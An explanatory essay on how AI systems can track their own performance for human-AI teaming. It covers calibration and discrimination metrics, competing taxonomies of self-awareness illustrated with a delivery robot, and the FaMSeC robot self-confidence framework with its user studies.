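# The kinds of AI self-awareness that human–AI coordination needs

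## The question, and how self-tracking is measured

In research on human–AI coordination, AI self-awareness is a system's ability to track its own performance, capabilities and limits. A program that reads X-rays and attaches a confidence to each reading has some of this ability, as does a delivery robot that estimates its chance of crossing a flooded car park before it sets out. The ability matters most when a person and a system share a job, because each task has to go to one of them, and a good estimate of which is likely to fail improves that choice.

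*Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out what researchers want to know about teams of people and AI systems. It comes from the US National Academies, private nonprofit institutions that advise the country on science, engineering and medicine. The committee wrote it for the Air Force Research Laboratory, so its examples lean towards military command, though little of its argument depends on the military setting. The report's summary sets a demanding standard for a good team, which is that the person and the AI system together perform better than either would alone. A system that raises a doctor's accuracy from 80% to 85% fails this test if the system alone gets 88%.

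Mica Endsley, who chaired the committee, had defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what comes next. Applying this idea to mixed teams, the committee concluded that teammates need up-to-date models of the task environment, each other and themselves. The task environment covers the goals, the plan, progress and who is doing which part, all of which can change during a mission. A person also needs to know how reliable the AI system is in the present situation, and the system may need an estimate of the person's state. People who notice that they are tired, overloaded or undertrained can pass work to a colleague. The committee thought that an AI system may similarly need a model of its own performance and limitations, so that it can alert a person to step in or attach accurate confidence levels to its outputs.

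The system's model of itself and the person's model of the system have to be consistent, because both describe the system. If the system flags its weak spots but the person believes it has none, the flags do little good.

The committee explains in a footnote that "self-awareness" covers only the tracking of performance and capabilities and "does not imply any form of consciousness". Suppose a car's satnav predicts a 30-minute drive home and the drive takes 36. The satnav can subtract one number from the other and store the result. If drives take an average of six minutes longer than predicted over fifty Friday evenings, the software can start adding six minutes to its Friday predictions. It then usefully tracks its own errors with only simple arithmetic and a table of past results. Anyone can check whether the predictions improved without deciding whether the satnav experiences anything.

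The committee's Research Objective 4-6 consists of three questions. Can AI self-awareness improve coordination between people and AI? Can a system develop an awareness of its own limitations that improves hand-offs to human teammates, at least in certain environments and tasks? And what types of AI self-awareness do such teams need? In a hand-off, the AI system passes a task or decision to a person, or the person passes one back. The second question is the easiest to test, because there is a record of whether the system kept each task or passed it on, and whether the one who did the task succeeded. The third is harder to answer, partly because researchers classify the types differently.

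### Monitoring and control

Psychologists who study human memory had already developed much of the vocabulary for self-tracking. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides mental processes into two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as learning or recalling a word, and the meta-level holds a running model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level. Control is the flow of information back down, which starts, continues or stops an activity.

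Monitoring means that an AI system estimates its own knowledge, ability or progress. Control means that it uses that estimate to decide what to do, such as proceed, stop or ask. The satnav's table of misses is an example of monitoring. Suggesting another route because its estimate for the usual one had become unreliable would be control.

Monitoring can exist without control. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence over it. A confidence score written to a log file that nobody reads likewise has no influence. The opposite failure, control based on poor monitoring, appeared in an earlier experiment by Nelson and a colleague. The experimenters told people to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but on the test they recalled 49%. Their rule for when to stop was sensible, but they overestimated how well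 they had learned the items.

Nelson and Narens separate prospective judgements, about a future performance, from retrospective ones, about an answer already given. A prospective estimate can spare the team a failed attempt by prompting a hand-off beforehand. A retrospective estimate can draw on evidence from the attempt itself, but it comes too late to prevent a failure. This is acceptable for a document, which can be corrected, but much less so for a car that has already entered a bend.

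Nelson and Narens also treat people's reports about their own minds as data to compare with behaviour, rather than assuming the reports are accurate. A student of optics treats a telescope in a similar way, examining it to find where it distorts, whereas an early astronomer might have trusted whatever it showed. A machine's stated confidence should be checked against its behaviour too, and with a machine the comparison is easy to run thousands of times.

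### Calibration and discrimination

The system attempts *n* tasks. For each task *i*, it gives a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Of all the tasks that received a confidence of 70%, about 70% should succeed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the tasks into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

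$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average confidence}_b - \text{success rate}_b\,\bigr|$$

A score of zero is perfect. Overconfidence is a cruder measure. It is the average predicted success minus the average actual success over all the tasks, when the difference is positive. A badly calibrated system can still score zero on overconfidence, because estimates that are too high on some tasks can cancel out estimates that are too low on others.

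Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Its common measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which has a much plainer meaning than its name. Pick one success and one failure at random. The AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{success}} = p_{\text{failure}})$$

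On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it shows how well a system tells its right answers from its wrong ones, which Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call metacognitive sensitivity. They warn that machine learning ordinarily uses the same measure for how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases, such as scans with and without a tumour.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

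$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It responds to calibration and discrimination together, so a single Brier score cannot tell an engineer which of the two needs work.

The difference between calibration and discrimination matters because they have different remedies. One can often fix calibration after the fact by fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual success in past results, then passing future confidences through it. Improving discrimination, as Li and Steyvers point out, typically takes changes to the system's architecture or training. If the system ranks a failure above a success, rescaling the confidences without changing their order won't swap the two. Measures that depend only on that order therefore stay the same, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses this property to separate discrimination from calibration.

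### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose two machines each attempt the same 100 tasks and solve the same 80. Machine A assigns 80% confidence to every task. Machine B assigns 90% confidence to the 80 tasks it solves and 60% to the 20 it fails.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80 | 80 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.08 |

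Machine A predicts an 80% chance of success every time and succeeds 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But every comparison of a success with a failure is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time.

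Machine B ranks the tasks perfectly, but its confidence is too low by 0.10 on 80 tasks and too high by 0.60 on 20, which gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. Its average overconfidence is only 0.04 because the two errors partly cancel.

Each machine could be paired with a person who gets 85% of such tasks right. With Machine A, the team can't use the confidence to decide which tasks to hand over. It can leave everything to the machine and get 80 right, or give everything to the person and get 85. With Machine B, the team can give the person exactly the 20 tasks the machine fails. If the person solves 85% of those, the team gets 17 more right, for a total of 97. Those 20 tasks may well be hard for people too, but even if the person solves only half of them, the total is 90, which is still better than either partner alone.

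So the machine with the worse calibration makes the better teammate. But calibration still matters for deciding which tasks to give the person. Suppose the team compares the person's success rate with Machine B's stated confidence and gives each task to whichever is higher. This works for a person who is right 85% of the time, because 85 lies between 60 and 90. A person who is right 95% of the time would receive all 100 tasks and get 95 right, although handing over only the 20 tasks where Machine B states 60% would have produced 99. A person who is right 55% of the time would receive none, and the team would stay at 80 instead of reaching 91. A table of Machine B's past results fixes this, since it shows that "90%" has always meant success and "60%" failure, but no such table can help Machine A.

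Real systems show the same split, though less cleanly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines 554 placement decisions by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI language model, of which 296 (53%) were correct. The model's raw confidence averaged 97%. Recalibration removed nearly all the overconfidence and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, but the confidence scores became no better at picking out the bad placements. The AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change well within the noise.

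*Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a real case close to Machine B. Of three language models of different sizes, the largest had the highest calibration error but was still the best at handing over cases below a confidence threshold. When each model skipped the fifth of a set of hard decisions it was least confident about, accuracy on the rest was 92.5%, 93.2% and 94.7%, from smallest to largest. The largest model was also more accurate before any cases were skipped, but it was still the best at ranking its own errors after correcting for that difference.

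### Between the two machines

In these cases, the system keeps a task if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes it on. *GLiDE* (2026) gives two quantities that describe how such a rule performs. Coverage is the share of tasks the system keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among those tasks. With a threshold of 75%, Machine B has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of zero. Machine A has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 20%, but it keeps no tasks if the threshold rises above 80%.

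The system may defer a remaining task, leaving that particular case to someone else, or abstain, which means not answering or not completing the task. *GLiDE* draws a related engineering distinction between a threshold that the surrounding application applies afterwards and an "I don't know" option that the model learns during training to select. An application can use both.

Most systems fall between A and B. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for language models on realistic factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its valid answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 still had to discard about 28%. Those answers are lost unless a person takes over the withheld questions, which takes up that person's time.

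Li and Steyvers derived a formula that shows how much a team gets for that time. Let θ be the machine's accuracy and *h* the person's, and let *d* be the distance between the machine's confidence on its successes and on its failures, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. An AUROC converts to *d* through $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person takes every task on which the machine's real chance of success is below *h*. The team's accuracy is then

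$$h\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

The first square bracket is the share of tasks that go to the person. With θ = 0.80 and *h* = 0.85, the formula gives 85% as *d* approaches zero and 97% as *d* grows without limit, which are the results for Machines A and B. An AUROC of 0.70 gives 87%, with the person doing roughly 60 of the 100 tasks, and an AUROC of 0.85 gives 90%, with the person doing roughly 40. These are modest gains over a person working alone, but the person also has much less to do.

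The same formula produces what Li and Steyvers call an inversion, in which the less accurate machine makes the better team. When the same person works with a machine that solves 85 tasks and has an AUROC of 0.60, the team solves about 87. With a machine that solves 80 and has an AUROC of 0.85, the team solves 90. Inversions disappear when the person performs at chance, because handing over a task then gains nothing and only the machine's accuracy matters. The calculation also assumes that people act correctly on the machine's confidence, which is a separate matter.

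### What the other partner gets wrong

The formula also assumes that the person does equally well on every task, including those the machine fails. In the 100-task example, the person makes 15 errors, and the team's score depends on where they fall. If none of them is among Machine B's 20 failures, the team gets all 100 tasks right. If all 15 are, the person solves only five of the tasks the machine hands over, and the team gets 85 right, the same as the person alone. Machine B tracks itself perfectly in both cases, so good hand-offs need partners who fail on different tasks as well as discrimination.

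Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, state that under the best possible rule for a single case, the case should go to the person when the person is more likely than the machine to be right about it. Applying the rule requires an estimate of each one's probability of being right. Self-awareness supplies the machine's estimate of itself, but the machine also needs an estimate of its teammate, which the National Academies committee listed as a separate model and gave its own research objective.

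That second estimate can lead to worse decisions when the person has information the system lacks. Suppose the system is right on 80% of one kind of scan. A doctor is right on 95% of them when she has treated the patient for years and on 55% when she hasn't, and half the patients are her own. The system has only the scan, so its best estimate of the doctor's accuracy is her average, 75%. It therefore keeps every case, and the team is right on 80%. If the doctor took just her own patients, the team would be right on 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a hand-over rule without access to the hidden information cannot in general close this kind of gap, however well calibrated it is. Here the doctor could close it by claiming her own patients, since she knows which they are.

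## Proposed ways to sort the kinds of self-awareness

The National Academies committee asked which types of self-awareness a team needs, but it didn't list any. Several groups of researchers have proposed lists, mostly for other purposes, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose one dispatcher looks after twelve small six-wheeled robots that deliver lunches at a university. On one robot, Unit 7, a wheel bearing is wearing out. That wheel's motor draws 3 amps while the other five draw 2 each, and the robot pulls to the left. Unit 7 can still drive on flat paths, but it sometimes gets stuck on a wet ramp.

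### What the knowledge is about

*A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2011) found that engineers were using the term in many different ways, and proposed a general definition. A self-aware part of a system must have information about its internal state, such as the current in Unit 7's motor. This is called private self-awareness. It must also have public self-awareness, which means knowing enough about its surroundings to work out how the rest of the system perceives it. Unit 7 has this kind of knowledge if it knows that the dispatcher's screen still lists it as healthy. The definition makes knowledge of the past optional, although a system can hardly track its own performance without it.

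They also distinguish knowing from acting. They call the process that turns a system's knowledge into behaviour "self-expression", which is close to what Nelson and Narens call "control".

The same survey describes the psychologist Ulric Neisser's five kinds of self, which members of the group later adapted into five levels for computers. *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems* (Chen, Faniyi and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest definitions.

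| Level | Neisser's counterpart | What the system knows | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | Ecological self | What is acting on it now, but not the source | One motor's current is high, so it cuts power to that wheel |
| Interaction awareness | Interpersonal self | That its own actions cause reactions around it | Steering slightly right keeps it straight |
| Time awareness | Extended self | What has happened and what is likely to happen | The current has risen for three weeks and will soon pass the safe limit |
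| Goal awareness | Private self | Its goals and constraints, in a form it can reason about | Lunch is due at 12:30, and the flat route gets there by 12:20 |
| Meta-self-awareness | Conceptual self | Which levels it has and how it is using them | Its wheel forecasts have been poor, so it switches to another forecasting method |

These computing categories match human psychology only loosely. Neisser's private self appears when someone first notices that nobody else can feel a particular pain, but its computing counterpart is awareness of goals. Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* that some of their translations keep only the spirit of the original.

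Stimulus awareness is the only level that all the others require, so the word "levels" is also misleading in suggesting that each one builds on the last. Designers can choose among the others, and Chen and colleagues advise including only those with an identified benefit, because the rest add overhead.

Lewis and colleagues add the condition that the system must be able to update what it knows, which excludes a good deal of ordinary software. Suppose Unit 7's manufacturer has programmed it never to climb a gradient above 8%, and the robot can't revise the figure as its wheel wears. The figure then reflects the programmer's knowledge of the robot, and the robot isn't self-aware in this respect. A satnav that uses its past errors to correct its Friday predictions would meet the condition.

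Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, also sort by what the knowledge is about, but they review mainly language models and identify four types. Metacognition is the ability to represent and reason about one's own cognitive state, including how confident to be in an output. Self-awareness is recognising one's own identity, knowledge and limitations. Social awareness is understanding others' knowledge, intentions and behaviour, as well as social norms. Situational awareness is assessing and responding to the context in which the system operates. Unit 7 would show metacognition if it was only 60% confident in its diagnosis of the wheel and ran a second check. It would show self-awareness if it knew it was bad at ramps, social awareness if it knew the dispatcher was busy with another robot, and situational awareness if it knew the ramp was wet.

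The committee's use of "self-awareness" covers parts of two of these types, because confidence belongs to metacognition and limitations belong to self-awareness. The division between self and situation is also awkward for a team. Unit 7 gets stuck when it has a weak wheel and the ramp is wet, so the dispatcher needs an estimate that combines the state of the wheel with the weather to predict whether the lunch will arrive.

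*AI Awareness* gives the example of a self-driving car with a subsystem that monitors the car's operating parameters and reports errors. Li and colleagues call this monitoring passive because the subsystem can't use its own evaluation to change how the car drives. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the car has monitoring without control. Such monitoring may still help a team if a person reads the reports and acts on them.

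### How the system comes by its knowledge

Unit 7 could learn about its wheel from its own motor or from a maintenance bulletin. A three-way division from 2022 takes account of this difference. It suits language models particularly well because they read a lot about AI systems, sometimes including themselves.

Self-knowledge, in this division, means knowing facts about the system that goes by a certain name. Unit 7 has self-knowledge about its bearing if it has stored a bulletin that lists the faults of every robot in the fleet. Introspection means getting some of these facts directly from one's own internal workings, without inferring them from outside evidence. The nearest equivalent for Unit 7 is reading its own motor current. Self-location means knowing which system one is, so that facts about that system change one's own predictions and actions. Without self-location, Unit 7 might correctly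 answer that Unit 7 should avoid wet ramps but still drive up one.

A test for introspection needs to compare a system's predictions about itself with another system's predictions about it. Suppose Unit 7 and Unit 8 are the same model and have the same records, and each forecasts its own deliveries and the other's. If Unit 7 forecasts its own deliveries better than Unit 8 does, it is probably using information that only it has. If Unit 8 does just as well, the forecasts may only reflect that some deliveries are harder than others, which either robot could learn from the records.

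Robotics researchers usually call the whole ability "competency self-assessment". *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) sorts the methods by type of algorithm into test-based, learning-based and knowledge-based. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) summarises the three categories. Test-based methods borrow from classical statistical testing, for example by measuring the distance between two probability distributions. Unit 7 might simulate its trip a thousand times and compare the spread of arrival times with the dispatcher's standard. Learning-based methods use machine learning to find out where a system is competent, so Unit 7 might train a model on its past trips to predict when it will get stuck. Knowledge-based methods rely on databases and similar structures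 that experts have filled in, where Unit 7 would look up which gradients a worn wheel can manage.

Methods often mix the categories. Israelsen and colleagues describe their method as mainly test-based, with some learning and expert knowledge. Evidence about a robot's competence can also come from a person. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) describes a robot that could handle corridors but not laboratory rooms. The robot asked a person for feedback about its competence and applied what it learned to other corridors, which limited how often it had to ask.

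The dispatcher might see the same "70%" whichever type of algorithm produced it, but knowing the type helps identify how the number could be wrong. A simulation may assume a wheel in better condition than the robot's, a model trained on summer trips may have had no data on ice, and an expert's table may predate the latest tyres.

The information can also reach the dispatcher raw or with a conclusion attached. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) distinguishes telemetry, in which a system transmits data about its own state without inferring anything, from what she calls autoreflection. Her example is a thermometer that reads 45°C. Sending only that number to a phone is telemetry. An autoreflective thermometer would rule out sunlight because it is midnight in winter, infer that something unusual was heating the room, query the smoke detector, revise its first estimate and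 activate a fireproof layer around its casing.

Unit 7 is using telemetry when it sends "wheel 4: 3 amps" to the dispatcher. An autoreflective Unit 7 would compare the 3 amps with the 2 it expects. It would rule out a hill as the cause because its map shows flat ground, and a heavy load because the other motors are normal. It would then conclude that the wheel is failing, stay off ramps and check whether its trips improve.

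Holly Lewis sets four conditions that a system must meet to be autoreflective. The system identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it. It can describe some of its own architecture, policies or limits, and it can use those descriptions as evidence about its present state. Finally, it can act on its conclusions and take in the results. A language model doesn't meet all four just by accurately predicting which questions it will get right, so a machine could rank its successes above its failures perfectly, as Machine B did in the 100-task example, without being autoreflective.

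The reverse can happen too, because the definition allows for imperfect reasoning. Unit 7 can still be autoreflective if it mistakes a bearing fault for a gearbox fault. The accurate forecast is more useful than the chain of reasoning for deciding which lunches to hand over. An explanation helps with other things, such as choosing a spare part. Telemetry may be enough for a dispatcher who knows the robots well and has time to interpret a reading of 3 amps, though that is harder with twelve robots out at lunchtime.

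### How much awareness a task calls for

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, argue for first working out what awareness a task requires. Otherwise, an engineer using one of these schemes might give a robot every kind of awareness it lists. The paper defines awareness as the abilities that let a system take in information, keep it and use it to pursue its goals. These abilities must be reliable and carry over to new conditions, so a thermostat that responds to temperature in one fixed way doesn't count. The paper leaves open whether AI systems could be conscious.

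The case for judging awareness relative to a task starts with how much AI systems differ. A swarm of firefighting drones and a network that reads medical images might both be aware in this sense, but no fixed set of tests would be fair to both. Researchers who compare animals have the same difficulty with crows and octopuses, whose bodies and social lives make different information important. These researchers adapt the task to the species while trying to measure the same underlying ability.

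Meertens and colleagues therefore set four requirements for any evaluation. It must suit the system's domain and score several dimensions separately instead of producing one total. It must work at any scale, since a swarm may have abilities that no single drone has. It must also predict how well the system will do its tasks, while measuring abilities general enough to compare across systems.

To meet these demands, an evaluator chooses a dimension of awareness, picks out abilities that belong to it and designs a set of tasks that exercise each ability. They suggest five dimensions for machines with bodies:

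- Spatial awareness concerns distance, direction and position.
- Temporal awareness concerns order, duration and change.
- Self-awareness, in a deliberately minimal sense, concerns the machine's own physical state, including faults and damage.
- Metacognitive awareness concerns its own processing, including how confident to be and when to opt out.
- Agentive awareness concerns which actions are open to it.

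For Unit 7, the evaluator might choose self-awareness as the dimension and fault detection as the ability. The tasks would be trips with a sound wheel, a slightly worn one and a badly worn one, on wet and dry ground, with light and heavy loads. The evaluator would record how consistently the robot detects the fault, whether it still does so when a sensor is noisy, and whether it copes with an unfamiliar kind of fault. Repeating this for other abilities gives a profile with a separate score on each dimension. The paper explains how to build such a test but leaves the tasks and metrics to the evaluator.

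The title comes from the idea that more information does not always improve performance. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and others with a robot swarm that moved goods around a warehouse. The robots knew either which quadrant a box was in or its exact location, and could either detect that they had a fault or diagnose which one. The combination of exact locations and fault diagnosis was not the most efficient. Similarly, a dispatcher with a spare robot may only need to know that Unit 7 has a bad wheel to send Unit 8 instead. A mechanic can determine later whether the bearing or the gearbox is to blame.

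### Where the schemes disagree

Four things that Unit 7 might know or do end up under quite different headings, depending on who is sorting.

| Unit 7… | National Academies | Lewis and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Meertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detects a fault in one wheel | Self-awareness | Private stimulus awareness | Self-awareness | Self-awareness |
| estimates a 70% chance of arriving on time | Self-awareness | Time and goal awareness | Mainly metacognition | Metacognitive awareness |
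| finds a flat route it can manage | Task environment | Goal awareness, then self-expression | Situational awareness | Agentive awareness |
| knows the dispatcher hasn't noticed the fault | Teammate awareness | Public self-awareness | Social awareness | Metacognitive awareness |

The schemes come closest to agreeing on the faulty wheel. They differ on the 70% estimate, even though accurate confidence levels are one of the two uses of self-awareness the committee had in mind. Under the narrow definition in *Just aware enough*, a robot could have excellent self-awareness without knowing how likely it is to succeed.

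The proposals also differ on what counts as awareness or self-awareness. A gradient limit that engineers have written into a database could support a knowledge-based method in the classification by Conlon and colleagues, but Lewis and colleagues would not call it self-awareness if the robot can't update it. A thermostat comes close to stimulus awareness, but Meertens and her co-authors don't consider it aware at all.

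None of these classifications sorts systems by whether their estimates are right. Israelsen and colleagues warn that high self-confidence doesn't show that a machine is competent, and they distinguish perceived from actual competency. Unit 7 could fit every row of the table and still misjudge its chances on most days, so calibration and discrimination have to be measured separately.

### The dispute over the word

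Many of the abilities in these lists have plainer names, such as error estimation, fault detection and self-assessment. One objection to the term "self-awareness" is that it makes them sound grander. Holly Lewis avoids the word "self" because it implies an inner life. Li and colleagues report other researchers' warning that a language model's apparent self-awareness may be sophisticated pattern recognition without any real representation of its own thinking.

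The choice of word could have practical effects. Meertens and colleagues cite survey research in which people who used language models more were more inclined to attribute experiences to the models, and say these attributions affect how willing people are to trust and rely on a system. A dispatcher who hears that Unit 7 is "self-aware" might expect it to notice a loose lid or a missing lunch, as a human courier would, even though it tracks only the current in six motors.

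The reply is that the committee's narrow definition leaves out consciousness, so anyone who uses it can test a claim of self-awareness against a record of results. "Error estimation" would also be too narrow a replacement, because it wouldn't cover other things Unit 7 may know, such as that its wheel is the problem and that it can still take flat routes.

This is a good defence of the committee's own usage, but people who haven't read the definition could still misunderstand the word. It is reasonable in a research paper that defines it. On the dispatcher's screen, "70% chance of arriving, wheel 4 weak" is shorter and harder to misread.

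### Four plain questions

In most cases, a description can replace the labels if it covers what the system tracks, when and on what evidence it does so, and how it uses the result.

Unit 7 could track a motor's current, its own chance of completing this delivery, or its usual success rate on ramps. Accuracy in one doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. For example, Unit 7 may measure the motor's current exactly but make a poor forecast from it.

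Israelsen and colleagues distinguish assessments made before, during and after a task. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) calls estimates made beforehand poor predictors in changing environments, and proposes that a robot compare its predictions with what it observes and reassess its chances when the two diverge. Unit 7 might leave the depot estimating a 95% chance of success, then lower that to 60% when it meets rain halfway. The dispatcher could easily have sent another robot from the depot, but now someone has to walk out and collect the lunch. If Unit 7 is already stuck, they also have to move it off the ramp. An assessment after the trip can help only with later deliveries.

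The evidence may be sensor readings, simulations, past results, an expert's table or a person's feedback. More of the same evidence doesn't always help. If the simulation wrongly assumes the wheel is healthy, more runs will repeat the mistake.

With its 60% estimate, Unit 7 could message the dispatcher, take the longer flat route, stop before the ramp or carry on as planned.

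## Robots that report their chances before a mission

A robot's forecast of its chances is most useful to a dispatcher before the robot leaves. Researchers based mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder have worked on such forecasts for about a decade. Their framework is called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), and Israelsen and colleagues describe it most fully.

Armed forces want the same ability. When DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, it said that autonomous systems could not give people real-time feedback when weather or lighting changed how well they worked. The programme paid for some of the later development of FaMSeC, which already existed.

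### A doughnut truck and five factors

Israelsen and colleagues explain the framework using the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors give some evidence of where the gang is. A human supervisor can approve or cancel each delivery before it starts, but can't steer the truck.

The truck plans its route with a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a set of possible states, such as "truck at junction 4, gang at junction 9". In each state the truck picks an action, such as turning left, and the model gives the probability of each state that could follow. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. The truck also gains or loses points at each step. In the example, it loses 100 points for a step on the road and 1,000 for capture, and gains 1,000 for arrival.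 A program called a solver then looks for the policy (a rule that picks an action in every state) with the highest expected total.

A delivery can go wrong because of any part of this process, and FaMSeC has a separate factor for each.

| Factor | What it assesses | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment quality | Whether the goals and points match what the supervisor wants | An ambiguous instruction |
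| Model quality | Whether the model's predictions match reality | A cruder model of how the truck and gang move |
| Solver quality | Whether the solver finds a good enough policy | Less computing time |
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the supervisor's standard | A tighter deadline or an extra stop |
| Past experience | What earlier deliveries suggest about this one | No earlier deliveries, or bad ones |

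Israelsen and colleagues give full methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality. Both methods assess how well the truck will do within a given model of the task. Alignment is harder to assess because it requires checking whether the model includes everything the supervisor cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can do this. Past experience could supply facts the designers lacked. For instance, if fuel became expensive, the gang might stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush, and another company's truck might be the first to encounter the change.

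### From simulated trips to a score

Outcome assessment requires the supervisor to set a standard, *z*\*, the lowest acceptable number of points. The truck simulates its plan many times, with new random moves by the gang each time, and records the total points from each run. It compares the distribution of totals, *f(z)*, with the standard. The surplus *U* is the average amount by which runs beat the standard, counting runs below it as zero. The shortfall *L* is the average amount by which runs miss the standard, counting runs above it as zero.

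$$U = \int_{z^*}^{\infty}(z-z^*)\,f(z)\,dz, \qquad L = \int_{-\infty}^{z^*}(z^*-z)\,f(z)\,dz$$

The score combines the two:

$$I_O = \frac{U^k - L^k}{U^k + L^k}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when surplus and shortfall balance. The constant *k*, which is 1 below, sets how sharply the score moves away from zero.

Suppose the truck simulates ten deliveries and the standard is zero points. In seven runs it arrives after four steps on the road and earns 1,000 − 400 = 600 points. In the other three the gang catches it after two steps, and it scores −1,200 each time. The surplus is 0.7 × 600 = 420 and the shortfall is 0.3 × 1,200 = 360, so the score is 60/780, or about 0.08.

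That score is almost neutral, even though the truck arrives 70% of the time, because a capture loses twice as many points as a delivery earns. The numerator, 60, is the average total. Dividing it by 780 shows that the average gain is small compared with what the truck could win or lose. A truck certain to earn 60 points would score 1.

If the supervisor raises the standard to 500 points, which means arriving within five steps, the seven successful runs still meet it. But the surplus falls to 0.7 × 100 = 70, the shortfall rises to 0.3 × 1,700 = 510, and the score drops to −0.76. The simulated chance of meeting the standard is 70% in both cases, so the score is not a probability, and nobody can check its calibration by counting successes alone. When only success or failure matters, the researchers use a version that replaces *U* and *L* with the shares of runs above and below the standard.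 Under either standard, it gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which converts back to a 70% chance.

The points version has another drawback, which Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. A supervisor who sees only the score can't tell whether a robot usually succeeds or usually fails. A robot that gains 20 points in nine runs out of ten and loses 60 in the tenth scores 0.5, and so does one that loses 20 points in nine runs and gains 540 in the tenth. In the success-or-failure version, the first robot scores 0.8 and the second scores −0.8.

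A robot can get a low score on a hard task even if it is good at its job. In one set of 10,000 simulated deliveries, the roads made the task so hard that the gang caught the truck slightly more than half the time, even though the truck followed the best possible policy.

Solver quality helps distinguish a hard task from a poor plan. Engineers first run a slow but powerful solver on many sample road networks, and train a model to predict how many points that solver would earn on a new network. Before a delivery, the truck simulates the plan from its own faster solver and compares the results with that prediction. A score of 1 means the two solvers do about equally well, while scores near 0 mean the truck's solver does much worse. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of an easy road network with several escape routes. When the truck's solver stopped before it finished working out a policy,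 every simulated run lost points and the outcome score was −1. Without the solver quality score, a supervisor might have blamed the roads and cancelled the delivery, when the solver only needed more computing time.

### What people did with the reports

In an earlier study that Israelsen and colleagues summarise, 255 people recruited online decided whether to approve or cancel doughnut deliveries. Those who saw reports of both outcome and solver quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. Participants could only approve or cancel, whereas many real supervisors can also take over the controls.

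In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants each guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive. Entering a crater ended the task. Debris knocked the robot into a neighbouring square if it was driving itself. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and places it had already visited.

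Before each task, the robot ran 100 simulations, scored the outcomes against a standard of zero and turned the score into a sentence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The scale had five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got these reports, while others got labels chosen at random. Everyone also did some tasks with no report. Separately, some participants had a robot that drove well, and others had one that made half its moves at random.

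Participants started each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they abandoned the task, and a tenth of a point for every move they made by hand. Thirty manual moves therefore lost them as many points as abandoning the task, so they were better off letting the robot drive whenever it was likely to succeed.

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with no report, but the size of the effect is less clear. Conlon and colleagues call it moderate and give a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But their own test statistic, 19.8 over 904 tasks, gives a V of about 0.15, which most researchers would call small. How well the robot drove had a larger effect, with a V of 0.35. People also abandoned more tasks when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably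 abandoned missions. That can still be a good result if the robot is expensive.

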